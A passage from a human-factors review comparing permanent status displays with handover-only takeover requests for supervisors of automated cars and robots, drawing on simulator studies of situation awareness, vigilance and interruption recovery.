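After allowing for how each group drove without a display, Hopkins found that drivers with the reliability display took over 1.8 seconds earlier at the junction and 2.2 seconds earlier on the straight road. Their steering was also steadier, but only at the junction, where its range was 8.5 degrees smaller than with the request. She suggests that the falling column made drivers look up, which helped them when they could see what was about to go wrong, as they could at the junction but not on the straight road.

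These are large differences, but Hopkins says the comparison was unfair. A failure followed every time the column fell, so the display gave drivers 26 seconds' warning, while the other group had six. She recommends that future experiments use a display that rises and falls throughout the drive. Her instructions may also have contributed to the differences. She told drivers with the reliability display that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, but her instructions for the takeover request did not include this.

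The averages also suggest that most drivers waited for the beep. The column had been falling for 20 seconds when the beep sounded, but drivers took over about three seconds after it on average. The decline seems to have prepared drivers to respond to the beep more often than it led them to take over beforehand. In the storeroom, a supervisor who behaved this way would watch the chance of success fall from 95% to 40% and keep her hand near the controls, but leave the bottle in the gripper until second 18.

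The drivers with the request may also have been prepared. Nearly all had their hands on the wheel before the failure, but to switch off the automation they had to turn the wheel by more than five degrees, brake or press a button. Because there was no danger of a crash, some may have chosen to wait and see what the car would do. Drivers who took over before the failure never experienced the swerve or the wrong turn, so they had less to correct. Their smoother driving therefore shows the value of acting early, but is not separate evidence that they understood the situation better.

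Hopkins found no significant difference between the two displays in trust, self-rated situation awareness, mental workload or how much drivers used the tablet in the last 30 seconds before a failure. The self-ratings are weak evidence, because drivers gave them at the end of each drive, after a second failure that did not always work as she intended. The tablet results are more informative, because drivers might have played the game less as the failure approached if the permanent display had made them monitor the car more closely than the request did.

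Hopkins reports that Helldin and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with the seven-level display took over faster than drivers without it, trusted the car less, and did more of their other task. In 2015, Stockert and colleagues tested a coloured bar for cruise control and found that drivers also responded faster, braking four seconds sooner on average, but trusted the system more and did less of their other task. Both experiments compared a permanent display with no display, so they support giving drivers information but cannot show whether a warning alone would have worked as well.

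### Permanent displays compared with one another

More recent work examines how a permanent display should look. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025) showed 18 young drivers eight-second videos of real roads, with one of three displays added to the windscreen view. The simplest was a small drawing of the car and its lane. The second was a more detailed drawing that also showed the surrounding traffic. The third used augmented reality to place markings directly over the lanes and vehicles in the video. In some videos a hazard appeared, such as a car drifting into the lane, and the drivers pressed a key or clicked a mouse to take over. They then answered six freeze-probe questions about the scene.

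In the most complex scenes, people answered 84% of the questions correctly with augmented reality, 64% with the simple drawing and only 24% with the detailed drawing. They also reacted fastest with augmented reality, after 0.6 seconds on average in these scenes, but were only slightly slower with the drawings. Reaction times differed most clearly in scenes of medium complexity, where people needed 0.8 seconds with augmented reality and 1.7 with the detailed drawing. Zhou, Luo and Kaner think people had to work harder to judge the movements of other vehicles from the drawing.

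The experiment had no group with only a warning, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Iowa result. Each average comes from just six people, who pressed a key and did not have to steer. The experiment mainly shows that permanent displays can differ greatly from one another. A good warning could easily outperform a badly designed permanent display, but that result would be weak evidence about whether information should be visible all the time.

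The choice of information also matters. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, found that drivers became worse at anticipating traffic conflicts when a takeover request was combined with information about the automation's capability. They became better at it when the display also included information about the surrounding traffic. Drivers who rely on a capability reading may watch it and pay less attention to the road. This is a more serious objection to the Iowa bar than the lack of a steering advantage, because it suggests that information about the machine can make drivers less aware of what is happening around it.

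Traffic information helped in this experiment, but the drawing of the surrounding traffic did very badly in the 2025 one. The displays and tasks differed, and the results for augmented reality suggest that the position of the information also matters. People using a drawing have to find the same vehicle on both the display and the road, while markings over the scene let them look at both together.

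### From the driver's seat to a remote screen

The benefit of earlier notice probably carries over to remote supervision, and could be larger there, because a supervisor needs longer than a driver to get a view of the problem. If the storeroom robot gave an alert at second 9, when the bottle slips for the second time, its supervisor would have 17 seconds before the bottle falls instead of eight. The alert wouldn't need a permanent display, but the software would have to recognise the trouble early enough. In the simulators, the experimenters knew when each failure would happen and could set the display to change beforehand.

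False alarms would also disrupt a supervisor's work more than a driver's. A driver only has to glance at the road ahead, while a supervisor with several robots has to interrupt one job to check another and may miss a real problem in the meantime. The Iowa experiment included false alarms but did not report whether drivers reacted more slowly as the alarms accumulated, and the reliability shown on the Toronto display never fell without a failure. So neither result shows how well an early alert would work over a full shift with robots that often become uncertain and then recover by themselves.

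A confidence bar is likely to lose more of its value when it moves to a remote screen. A driver can compare the bar with the view through the windscreen and can feel the car start to drift. For a remote supervisor, the bar may be the only thing on the screen apart from the robot's name, so she has nothing to check a mistaken reading against. Pairing the bar with a camera view would avoid this. The 2025 results suggest marking the relevant objects directly on that view, which is easier on a remote screen than on a windscreen because the supervisor is already looking at video.

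Continuous information may also help more with robots than it did in the driving simulators. Every announced failure in the Iowa experiment required the same response, taking the wheel and returning to the lane, so drivers needed to be ready but had little to diagnose. A robot arm might be losing its grip on a wet bottle, pulling on a jammed drawer or reaching for the wrong shelf, and each problem needs a different response. A supervisor who has seen the grip tighten twice already has a good idea of what is wrong, but if she had only seen a bar drop to yellow, she would still have to look for the problem.

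## Do people who supervise robots understand more when the robot's state stays visible?

Often they do, if the display shows something they couldn't easily work out for themselves, such as why the robot changed course or what is likely to happen next. But few robot experiments measure understanding directly, and most of those compare a more detailed permanent display with a less detailed one, not with showing nothing until the robot needs help.

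### Fetching a snack from another room

Of the robot experiments, *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two designs. Thirty people asked for water, crisps or fruit, and a mobile manipulator called Stretch 3 fetched the item from another room. Everyone tried two versions. In the hidden version, people heard nothing while the robot worked. It retried failed grasps by itself, and they learned of a problem only if the whole task failed. In the visible version, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the person, announced broad stages such as navigating, searching, grasping and recovering, and showed progress on a tablet.

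In video recordings, people faced something relevant to the task for 84.6% of the robot's working time with live updates and 15.8% without. They rated the clarity of what was going on at 4.31 out of 5 with updates and 3.12 without, and 83% preferred the updates. Ratings of how engaged and accompanied they felt rose most, from 3.08 without updates to 4.45 with them.

The large difference in attention doesn't show that people learned more. They had almost nothing to look at in the hidden version, and a talking humanoid is hard to ignore. Spending 85% of the time watching one robot fetch crisps would be a serious problem for a supervisor with other robots to look after.

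The job did not take longer overall with the updates. Getting started took 50 seconds instead of 33, because people had more to confirm, but the total averaged 187 seconds with updates and 196 without (p = 0.27). With updates, the robot also needed fewer attempts to grasp the item, averaging 1.8 instead of 2.2. Zhao and colleagues think this offset the slower start, in which case the updates themselves did add time.

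The experiment did not use freeze probes, which pause a task to test what people understand, so the only evidence of understanding is people's own ratings. It did not measure mental workload, and nobody took control of the robot. Only the visible version asked people to approve another attempt after a failure. People rated that version as more dependable, but the dependability scale included their sense of control, so being asked for permission could explain some of the gain.

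The hidden version also gave people less information than a handover-only design would, because the robot never asked them for help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that notifying people only of failures might bring similar benefits with less interruption, but they did not test this.

### How much is shown, and when

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed two decades of research and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. Nine measured situation awareness. Some of those found that more transparency improved awareness and others found no effect, but none found that it made awareness worse.

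All 17 experiments varied how much information people saw, not when they saw it, and the people with the least information typically still had a basic display. Newer work often does the same. For example, *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) varied how rich the feedback was while people shared control with a robot. Such experiments can show which information is worth having, but not whether a supervisor needs it before the alarm.

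A few of the reviewed experiments did ask people to step in. In two by Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015), people supervised several drones, steered them around hazards by hand and searched for objects. Awareness improved when the display showed changes to a drone's flight path, and also when the drone could send messages about its abilities, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". People also had a lower workload and began evasive manoeuvres sooner. But the quoted message is much like a takeover request, since it specifies which controls the person should take and which to leave alone, so a handover-only design could include it just as easily.

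Extra information helped less when people could have guessed it. Guznov and colleagues (2020) had people watch a simple robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In one version, the robot reported what it had detected and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. A fuller version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. The added explanation didn't improve awareness, and people reported a higher workload, apparently because they had more to read.

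Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators suggest that people understand more when a system explains events than when it only reports them. When the system reported only which equipment had failed, operators responded faster but did not rate their awareness higher. When it also reported why, they rated their awareness higher. In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators were no more aware with these screens, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention. The storeroom supervisor could have the same trouble if the robot's reasoning appeared on a different screen from its camera views.

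These effects vary too much for an average to be very informative. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That result concerns performance rather than awareness, but it is a reason not to assume that a more informative display will improve takeovers.

### The robotic mule

A series of experiments studied the robotic mule described earlier, under the name "autonomous squad member". *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays. The simplest showed the robot's status and actions. The others added, in turn, its reasons, its predictions and how uncertain those predictions were. People watched the simulated robot travel a route with obstacles while also looking out for targets, and the simulation paused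 so they could answer questions.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports results for each level of situation awareness. The displays made no difference to perception, probably because even the simplest one showed the robot's status. Comprehension and projection were both best with the display that included predictions but not uncertainty. With that display, comprehension was significantly better than with reasons alone, and projection was significantly better than with either of the simpler displays.

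The projection result is not very surprising, because people who had seen a predicted outcome on the screen could repeat it, while the others had to work it out. The gain in comprehension is more interesting. It may mean that people understand a decision more easily when they can see its expected downsides.

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) also had people watch the robot and look for threats. The 60 participants had greater awareness with the fuller displays and reported no difference in workload. The two publications describe very similar experiments, possibly the same one, so they may not independently confirm each other.

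An earlier US Army study of the same robot, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found no clear benefit. It split 45 students evenly among three displays, and all of them watched a vehicle icon move across a map through six scenarios. The simplest display had coloured icons for the state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, communications and perception. The second added zones on the map that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground or likely shelling. The third added predicted resource levels and marked which information was uncertain.

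The students answered eight questions repeatedly, with these average scores:

| Question | Status | Status and zones | Status, zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many times have you stopped for questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
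| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What kind of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

Boyce and colleagues compared all three groups on the first four questions, where the averages were 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. An overall test suggested that the display made some difference (p = 0.014), but no two displays differed significantly when compared directly. The researchers dropped the question about stops for statistical reasons. The two groups with zones also did not differ, even with two of the hazard questions included (p = 0.98).

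Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to compare the groups on the questions in the last three rows, although those rows seem to show a large benefit. The simplest display had no hazard zones, so the correct answer for the group using it would have been "I don't know".

An experiment comparing continuous and handover-only information would run into the same problem. If the experimenter froze the storeroom at second 12, the supervisor with the grey tile could not know where the bottle sat in the gripper, and her score would show only that the screen had been empty. A fairer test would freeze the task a few seconds after the alarm, when both supervisors have the same information but only one has been able to follow the slip from the start.

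The Army result is also weaker evidence against showing predictions than it seems. None of the eight questions was about what would happen next, although predictions were one of the main additions to the third display. The groups were small, and Boyce and colleagues say the results are best treated as a pilot. The students had no second task and no way to intervene, and the researchers kept a camera on them in case they started to fall asleep.

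Even so, the students' comments suggest that people can ignore information always on the screen. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the current-status icon when asked what they had found useful, and nobody named the predicted-status icon.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe a later squad-member experiment, which added the factors behind what the basic display showed. This did not improve awareness. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that people lost confidence in the robot after it made mistakes, even when they could see its reasoning. That may be sensible, since supervisors need to check an unreliable robot more closely.

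### Watching more than one machine

Supervisors often look after several robots, and their understanding can suffer even when the total amount of work stays the same. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 12 students work with two kinds of simulated system. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a job. The other kept a ship on its planned path, and the student had to decide whether to leave it alone, watch it more closely or take over.

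When students monitored two systems at once instead of one at a time, their average awareness score fell from 25.0 to 16.6. They also reported a higher workload and felt further out of the loop. The score was 18.2 when the two systems were of the same kind and 15.1 when they were of different kinds. The mix made no significant difference when students monitored the systems one at a time. Xu and colleagues point out that people need a separate mental model for each kind of system. By that reasoning, two identical delivery robots should be easier to supervise than one delivery robot and one robot arm.

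These scores are self-ratings from a questionnaire called the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). People rate how much attention the situation demands, how much they can give, and how well they understand the situation. The usual scoring subtracts the demand rating, so monitoring two systems can lower the score even if people understand each system as well as before.

In a second experiment with 22 students, Xu and colleagues compared a display of basic information with one that also gave reasons. With reasons, the average awareness score rose from 17.5 to 22.6, accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, and workload fell. However, the higher accuracy may come from extra help with the tasks rather than a better understanding of the automation. For the vehicle assistant, the fuller display showed the calculations behind a recommendation. All the students had the formulas, but those with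 the basic display had to do the arithmetic themselves. For the ship, the fuller display analysed the abnormal readings to help with diagnosis.

The second experiment also did not vary the number of systems, so it can't show whether reasons make up for what people lose by monitoring two at once. Each additional permanent display leaves less time for the others. If the storeroom supervisor looked at six robots in turn for three seconds each, every robot would be out of her view for 15 seconds at a time. The bottle goes from its first slip to the alarm in 14 seconds, so she could miss the whole decline even if she never looked away from her screens.

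Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) used a setting much like hers in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. In their experiment, 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles through permanent camera feeds and status messages while also counting objects in pictures. When a vehicle reached certain hazards, it stopped and requested help, and the person had to drive it past. People averaged 22 out of 30 on freeze probes during the first mission.

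Everyone used the same live display, but three groups reviewed their first mission in different ways before starting a second. One group watched a replay with coloured highlights for hazards and the vehicles' autonomy, another watched a plain recording, and the third got only a spoken description. Average awareness rose to 24, with no significant difference between the groups. Everyone had some kind of review, so the improvement may simply come from practice. The experiment therefore does not show whether better training could replace some of what a permanent display provides.

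### Why the results differ

A permanent display can improve people's awareness of one thing without improving their awareness in general. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people walk through a cluttered room while a four-legged robot went ahead to find places where they were needed. Half saw the robot's position and planned path on a phone. The others saw the same information through augmented-reality glasses, which drew the path on the floor and a red sphere above the robot.

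At the first of three freeze probes, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But the glasses did not make people significantly better at understanding what the robot was doing or predicting what it would do. They also did not help people notice a toy car crossing their path or an obstacle at head height. Both displays showed the next 4.5 metres of the robot's planned path, but people answered questions about what would happen next less accurately than questions about the present.

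Eye tracking suggests why. People wearing the glasses looked at the map less, but spent much of the time saved looking at the virtual markings rather than the room. The storeroom supervisor might likewise watch the grip-force gauge so closely that she misses a colleague stepping in front of the robot.

Results also depend on how awareness is measured. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on a helicopter crew's drone-planning system in which awareness was measured in two ways for the same displays. Awareness improved with transparency when measured with freeze probes, but not when measured with SART, a self-rating questionnaire. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both relied on self-ratings, so the gains they found are weaker evidence of understanding than the freeze-probe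 results for the robotic mule.

Having a second task may explain some of the disagreement about the mule. The students in the Army experiment that found no effect had only the robot to watch, so they could piece together what was happening from a simple display. People in the later experiments were also looking for threats, and a display that showed the reason or the likely outcome would have saved them more effort. But the experiments also differed in their questions and displays, so a direct test would have to give the same displays to people with and without a second task.

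People may also pay more attention to a robot if they might have to control it. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a moderately positive pattern across experiments in which people supervised a system and could intervene, but no clear pattern when people only monitored it. People only monitored the robot in the mule experiments, so those results may underestimate how much a supervisor would learn from the display if she knew she might have to intervene.

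## How much of the benefit survives when attention lapses?

In a simulation of an automated ship, people chose the right response to an alarm 80% of the time after watching the display continuously, but only 58% of the time after two minutes on another task. Vibration and lighting can convey some information to people who are looking elsewhere, but there is less evidence that this improves takeovers. The experiments were also much shorter than a supervisor's shift, lasting minutes rather than hours.

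### Why a visible display can go unseen

Bainbridge described a decline in attention that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as becoming less likely to notice rare but relevant events as monitoring goes on. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), performance declined within 12 minutes when people followed a target in a driving task while responding to signals. *Mind the road* (2025) found that drivers' responses to hazards in a simulator slowed slightly over time when the car was partly automated, but stayed fairly stable when they drove manually.

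Some researchers doubt that the decline in vigilance matters outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters produce it by imposing an artificial vigil. A 2025 review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, however, reports that people also miss more events over time in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The decline does not always occur, though. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people supervising an automated system performed no worse over time, although the brain activity associated with monitoring weakened.

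Asking supervisors to confirm that they are awake does not solve the problem. Railways have long required drivers to hold down a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals, but drivers learn to do this automatically and can keep doing it after they stop paying attention. A "still watching" button on the storeroom screen would probably have the same weakness.

Even an alert supervisor looks at some parts of a screen more than others. Zhou and colleagues list four influences from earlier research: how much something stands out, how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, how useful it would be to look, and how much effort looking takes. In their own study, 12 novices watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots. Most concentrated on a few of the six camera views. Participants were especially likely to switch to the other robot when it was handling something precisely,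 and less likely to when it was driving or idle.

One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck, and paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. Others realised, when they reviewed their own eye movements, that they tended to disengage when a scene became predictable. This pattern of attention would help people notice a slipping bottle, but not a delivery robot that has stopped in a corridor and needs help.

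Which robot actions drew people's gaze also depended on the scenario. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), participants' rankings of these actions agreed at 0.24 overall, but at 0.54 to 0.70 among those who watched the same scenario. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to talk aloud to the robots to stay focused, so real supervisors may be less attentive. Eight minutes is also too short to show how much attention declines over a working day.

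A supervisor's information also goes out of date. If she last checked the storeroom at second 3, she may still think the grip is firm when the alarm sounds.

### How often must a supervisor look?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a supervisor needs 4 seconds to understand a problem if she has looked at the robot recently, and 20 seconds if she starts from nothing. A briefing that opens with the takeover request cuts the 20 seconds to 12. Let *p* be the chance that she looked recently. With a permanent display and no briefing, her average time in seconds is:

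4*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 16*p*

This is less than 12 only if *p* is greater than 0.5, so the permanent display beats the briefing on average only if she has looked recently more than half the time.

The value of *p* depends on how many robots she has. Suppose she views *N* robots in turn for 5 seconds each, and a look counts as recent for 15 seconds from the moment it begins. A full round takes 5*N* seconds, so *p* is 15/(5*N*), up to a maximum of 1.

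| Robots | Chance of a recent look (*p*) | Average time with the permanent display | Time with the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 0.75 | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 8 | 0.375 | 14 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 12 | 0.25 | 16 seconds | 12 seconds |

Fatigue has the same effect as extra robots. If a tired supervisor with four robots spends half her time looking away from the screens, each round takes 40 seconds instead of 20, and *p* falls to 0.375, the same value as if she had eight robots.

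Averages can mislead when there is a deadline. With the permanent display, she takes either 4 seconds or 20, although the average is 14. Suppose she has eight robots and 15 seconds to understand the problem. The briefing always lets her understand it in time, while the permanent display does so in only 37.5% of cases. If she has only eight seconds, as in the storeroom, the permanent display still works in 37.5% of cases, but the briefing never does. The permanent display is therefore better when time is very short, even if she has many robots.

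The model assumes that supervisors look at robots in a fixed order, but real supervisors will probably return sooner to a robot that seems to be struggling. That raises *p* for problems that build up visibly and lowers it for robots that seem to be fine. The model also assumes that looking means understanding, although drivers in the Iowa experiment missed most silent failures with the road in plain view. It leaves out two benefits of the permanent display, which can let the supervisor step in before the alarm and can show her a silent failure that would never trigger a briefing. It also leaves out the work she could do if she did not have to watch, which counts against the permanent display.

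The result also depends on when we assume a look stops being recent. If that happens 15 seconds after she looks away, rather than 15 seconds after she starts looking, the two designs break even at eight robots instead of six.

### Displays that reach people who are not looking

Designers can also try to inform people through touch or peripheral vision, so they don't have to turn to a screen. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Rice University, tested vibrations on the upper arm. The analysis covers 134 students who played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself for 16 minutes. Half learned five vibration patterns, each standing for one event ahead: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road. The other half memorised a list of the same events but felt no vibrations.

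| | With vibrations | Without vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of five | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.40 | 9.36 |

The vibrations gave people more information about the road without disturbing the game, and most people did not find them disruptive. But they largely replaced looking up, which people with the vibrations did about once every 26 seconds of driving, compared with once every 7 seconds for those without. People relying on the vibrations would therefore be less likely to notice a hazard that the car had missed.

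Pandey questioned some people during the drive and others after it. The timing made no significant difference to how many events they identified, which averaged 3.94 during the drive and 3.64 afterwards. But people with the vibrations looked up 22 times if they were questioned during the drive and 50 times if they were questioned afterwards. Pandey suggests that those questioned afterwards looked more to help themselves remember. Without the vibrations, the number of looks did not differ significantly.

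Identifying an event is an easy test for people who have just felt its code on their arm. Pandey also asked about perception, understanding and prediction. The vibrations significantly improved perception for two of the five events, understanding for two and prediction for one. People did worst on roadworks, probably because its pattern felt too similar to the one for an animal on the road. A robot arm can fail in far more than five ways, so a supervisor might only be able to learn from a vibration which robot to look at.

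The vibrations came 25 seconds before each event, so they were partly an early warning, like the Iowa bar. Because nobody had to take control, the experiment can't show whether knowing about an event led to a better response.

*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) reports a University of Twente experiment that did include takeovers. It compared three designs with 37 drivers, who could read news or choose music on a tablet while a simulated car drove through slow traffic. The first design gave only warning sounds. The second added a status icon behind the steering wheel. The third replaced the icon with lights, which were blue around the steering wheel while the automation was working and yellow or red beside the windscreen to show where to look. It also vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene.

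When the car approached a merging lane, the second and third designs alerted drivers only visually, and drivers noticed the lights in 83% of cases but the icon in only 41%. In one complex road layout, drivers with the lights also answered more freeze-probe questions about perception correctly than those with the icon. The lights had no such advantage when another car was overtaking, because nearly everyone noticed it with any of the designs.

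None of this led to better interventions. Drivers had an accident in 20% of the critical situations with the lights and seat vibration, 13% with the icon and 15% with sounds alone, but these differences were not significant. Van den Beukel and colleagues think the combination of lights, sound and vibration may have startled people. Seventeen drivers said the design attracted their attention but was too much. A gentle light might therefore help direct a supervisor to a struggling robot, but the takeover request itself needs a clear instruction more than a stronger alert.

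Another option is to move the distraction closer to what the person should be watching. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, had 88 drivers watch for numbers, either on the windscreen or on a tablet near the gear lever. Some also drove manually for 30 seconds on four occasions. After about 13 minutes, everyone had 4.8 seconds to avoid two crashed cars. Drivers who had both the windscreen task and the manual driving reacted 0.55 seconds faster than those who had neither, and their steering varied 37% less.

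By analogy, a robot's supervisor could do paperwork beside the camera views and occasionally move an arm by hand. But the drivers' task kept their eyes on the numbers, so the benefit may have come from looking in the right direction when the request arrived. The experiment did not test whether they understood the traffic beforehand. Dillmann and colleagues also had to exclude 52 of the 140 people they recruited, mostly because of software errors.

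### Catching up after an interruption

When a supervisor takes over one robot in a fleet, her attention to all the others lapses. While she lowers the bottle onto the shelf, her picture of the others goes out of date. Other demands on her attention can also interfere with the takeover. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), remote vehicle operators rated their situation awareness slightly lower as the mental demands on them rose, although the ratings stayed medium to high. The study suggests letting operators handle one request without other work.

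Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Situation awareness recovery*, use the title term to mean rebuilding awareness after it has degraded. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested how well a display can speed up this recovery. Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power, from a simulated system that holds a ship in position. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. In half the scenarios, they spent roughly the last two minutes before the alarm on another task. In half the scenarios, the display also had arrows marking the readings that had changed significantly.

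| Before the alarm | Correct responses without arrows | Correct responses with arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Watched continuously | 80% | 70% |
| Two minutes on another task | 58% | 78% |

The arrows significantly improved accuracy after an interruption, but made no significant difference when people had been watching continuously. They improved speed much less. Without arrows, correct responses took 14.6 seconds after continuous watching and 26.4 seconds after an interruption. Adding arrows reduced the time after an interruption to 23.9 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain that the arrows showed what had changed but did not help people remember what they had been doing.

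These measurements can replace the invented times in the model if the arrows count as the briefing and continuous watching counts as a recent look. The permanent display then gives faster responses if *p* is above about 0.21, which holds for up to 14 robots. It gives more accurate responses only if *p* is above about 0.91, so the arrows are more accurate with as few as four robots. The better design therefore depends on whether a slow response or a wrong one does more damage.

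This calculation is rough. People probably learn more from two minutes of continuous watching than from a five-second look, which would make the permanent display seem better than it is. But the interrupted students had seen the start of each scenario, so they knew more than a supervisor who has seen only a grey tile.

A list of changes can help more than arrows, at least when the only task is to spot changes. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people watched about 50 aircraft on a map and reported important changes, with interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. The map always showed the current situation, but people took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened while they were away. With an automatic log of changes, these times fell to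 1 and 10 seconds, and nobody missed a change.

An instant replay at 20 times normal speed was worse than no aid, at 22 and 32 seconds, yet people still used it about 30 times in each 15-minute scenario. So the "short history" on the storeroom's handover screen should probably be a list, such as "grip tightened twice, force at limit", and not a video. However, a replay of one gripper would be easier to follow than a replay of 50 aircraft.

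Logs can also make performance worse. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) gave 62 students a harder naval simulation, where they had to classify aircraft, judge how soon each threat would arrive and fire missiles. Some had a permanent log of changes, some had a timeline and others had no aid. People with either aid took longer to resume work after an interruption and defended the ship less well than those without one. Eye tracking suggested that people without an aid took in more of the screen. Hodgetts and colleagues think the extra displays may have narrowed people's attention because the people were already busy.

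A robot's supervisor has to decide and act as well as spot changes, so her work is closer to the harder simulation. Aids can still help with complex tasks. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a 2014 study in which assistance after interruptions made people supervising a simulated drone mission faster and more accurate.

### How long does the benefit last?

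Some of what people learn from a display lasts longer than their attention to it. Pandey's participants could still name most of the events after the drive, up to about 20 minutes after feeling the vibrations. A supervisor might likewise remember that one robot has been having trouble with wet bottles, which would help her diagnose the next alarm. Her knowledge of what a robot is doing now doesn't last nearly as long. In the ship simulation, two minutes away lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points and added almost 12 seconds to a correct response.

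To work out from those losses what share of the benefit survives, an experiment would also need a group that had never seen the display before the alarm. If that group got 50% of its responses right, the interrupted students' 58% would mean that about a quarter of the 30-point advantage from watching had survived.

There is even less evidence on how the benefit changes over a working day. The talking robot in Zhao and colleagues' experiment held people's attention well, but each job took only about three minutes. The Twente trials lasted two or three minutes, the ship scenarios about five, the aircraft scenarios 15, and the Iowa drive about 40. None of these experiments tested a permanent display against a briefing in both the first and sixth hours of a shift.

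Failures were also far more frequent than they should be with a reliable robot. The Iowa drivers had 12 failures or false alarms in 40 minutes, and the people watching aircraft had about 36 changes to report in 15 minutes. Vigilance could decline much more steeply in a supervisor whose robots need help once a day.

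## How much can a permanent display show before understanding suffers?

Researchers have not found a specific number of items beyond which a display becomes too full to understand. More detail usually helps people whose main job is to read the display. It tends to do more harm when they are also controlling something by hand or looking at a crowded scene. The strongest warning against showing detail permanently comes from an experiment with Army pilots, but its averages contradict some of its conclusions.

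### An extra panel for Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army pilots with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each pilot did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator, in four ten-minute sessions. They had to press a button when a light came on, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, use a joystick to hold a drifting circle inside a square, and pump fuel to keep two draining tanks near a set level.

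Software could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a novice, or slightly better. It estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way. The software picked a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and picked one to give back to the pilot when the estimate fell below a lower threshold.

The "opaque" display showed pilots the four tasks and a row of switches that turned the automation for each task on or off. The "transparent" display added one panel, which plotted the estimated workload over the last ten seconds and the next five. The panel also marked the two thresholds and let pilots adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions. It therefore showed why a task might pass between pilot and automation, but not how well the automation was performing it. Pilots with the opaque display could still see every task,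 so they had far more information than a supervisor with a grey tile.

Vogl and colleagues also varied who decided whether a task was automated. In voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot chose whether to do so. In forced sessions, the software moved tasks between the pilot and the automation, and pilots could not overrule it. Every pilot tried all four combinations. The simulator froze at intervals so that pilots could answer questions about the situation, and they rated their workload every 30 seconds and again after each session.

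Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased pilots' workload, made them less efficient at multitasking, and reduced their comprehension and projection. It did not significantly change their perception or how they rated their own workload. The researchers recommend hiding such a panel by default when work is demanding, offering it on demand or in training, and letting pilots approve each handoff except in emergencies.

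Their averages support only part of this. Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign on the scores for multitasking and the lights, so that a higher number always means more workload. The table below omits the minus sign, so higher scores are better in every row except the last two.

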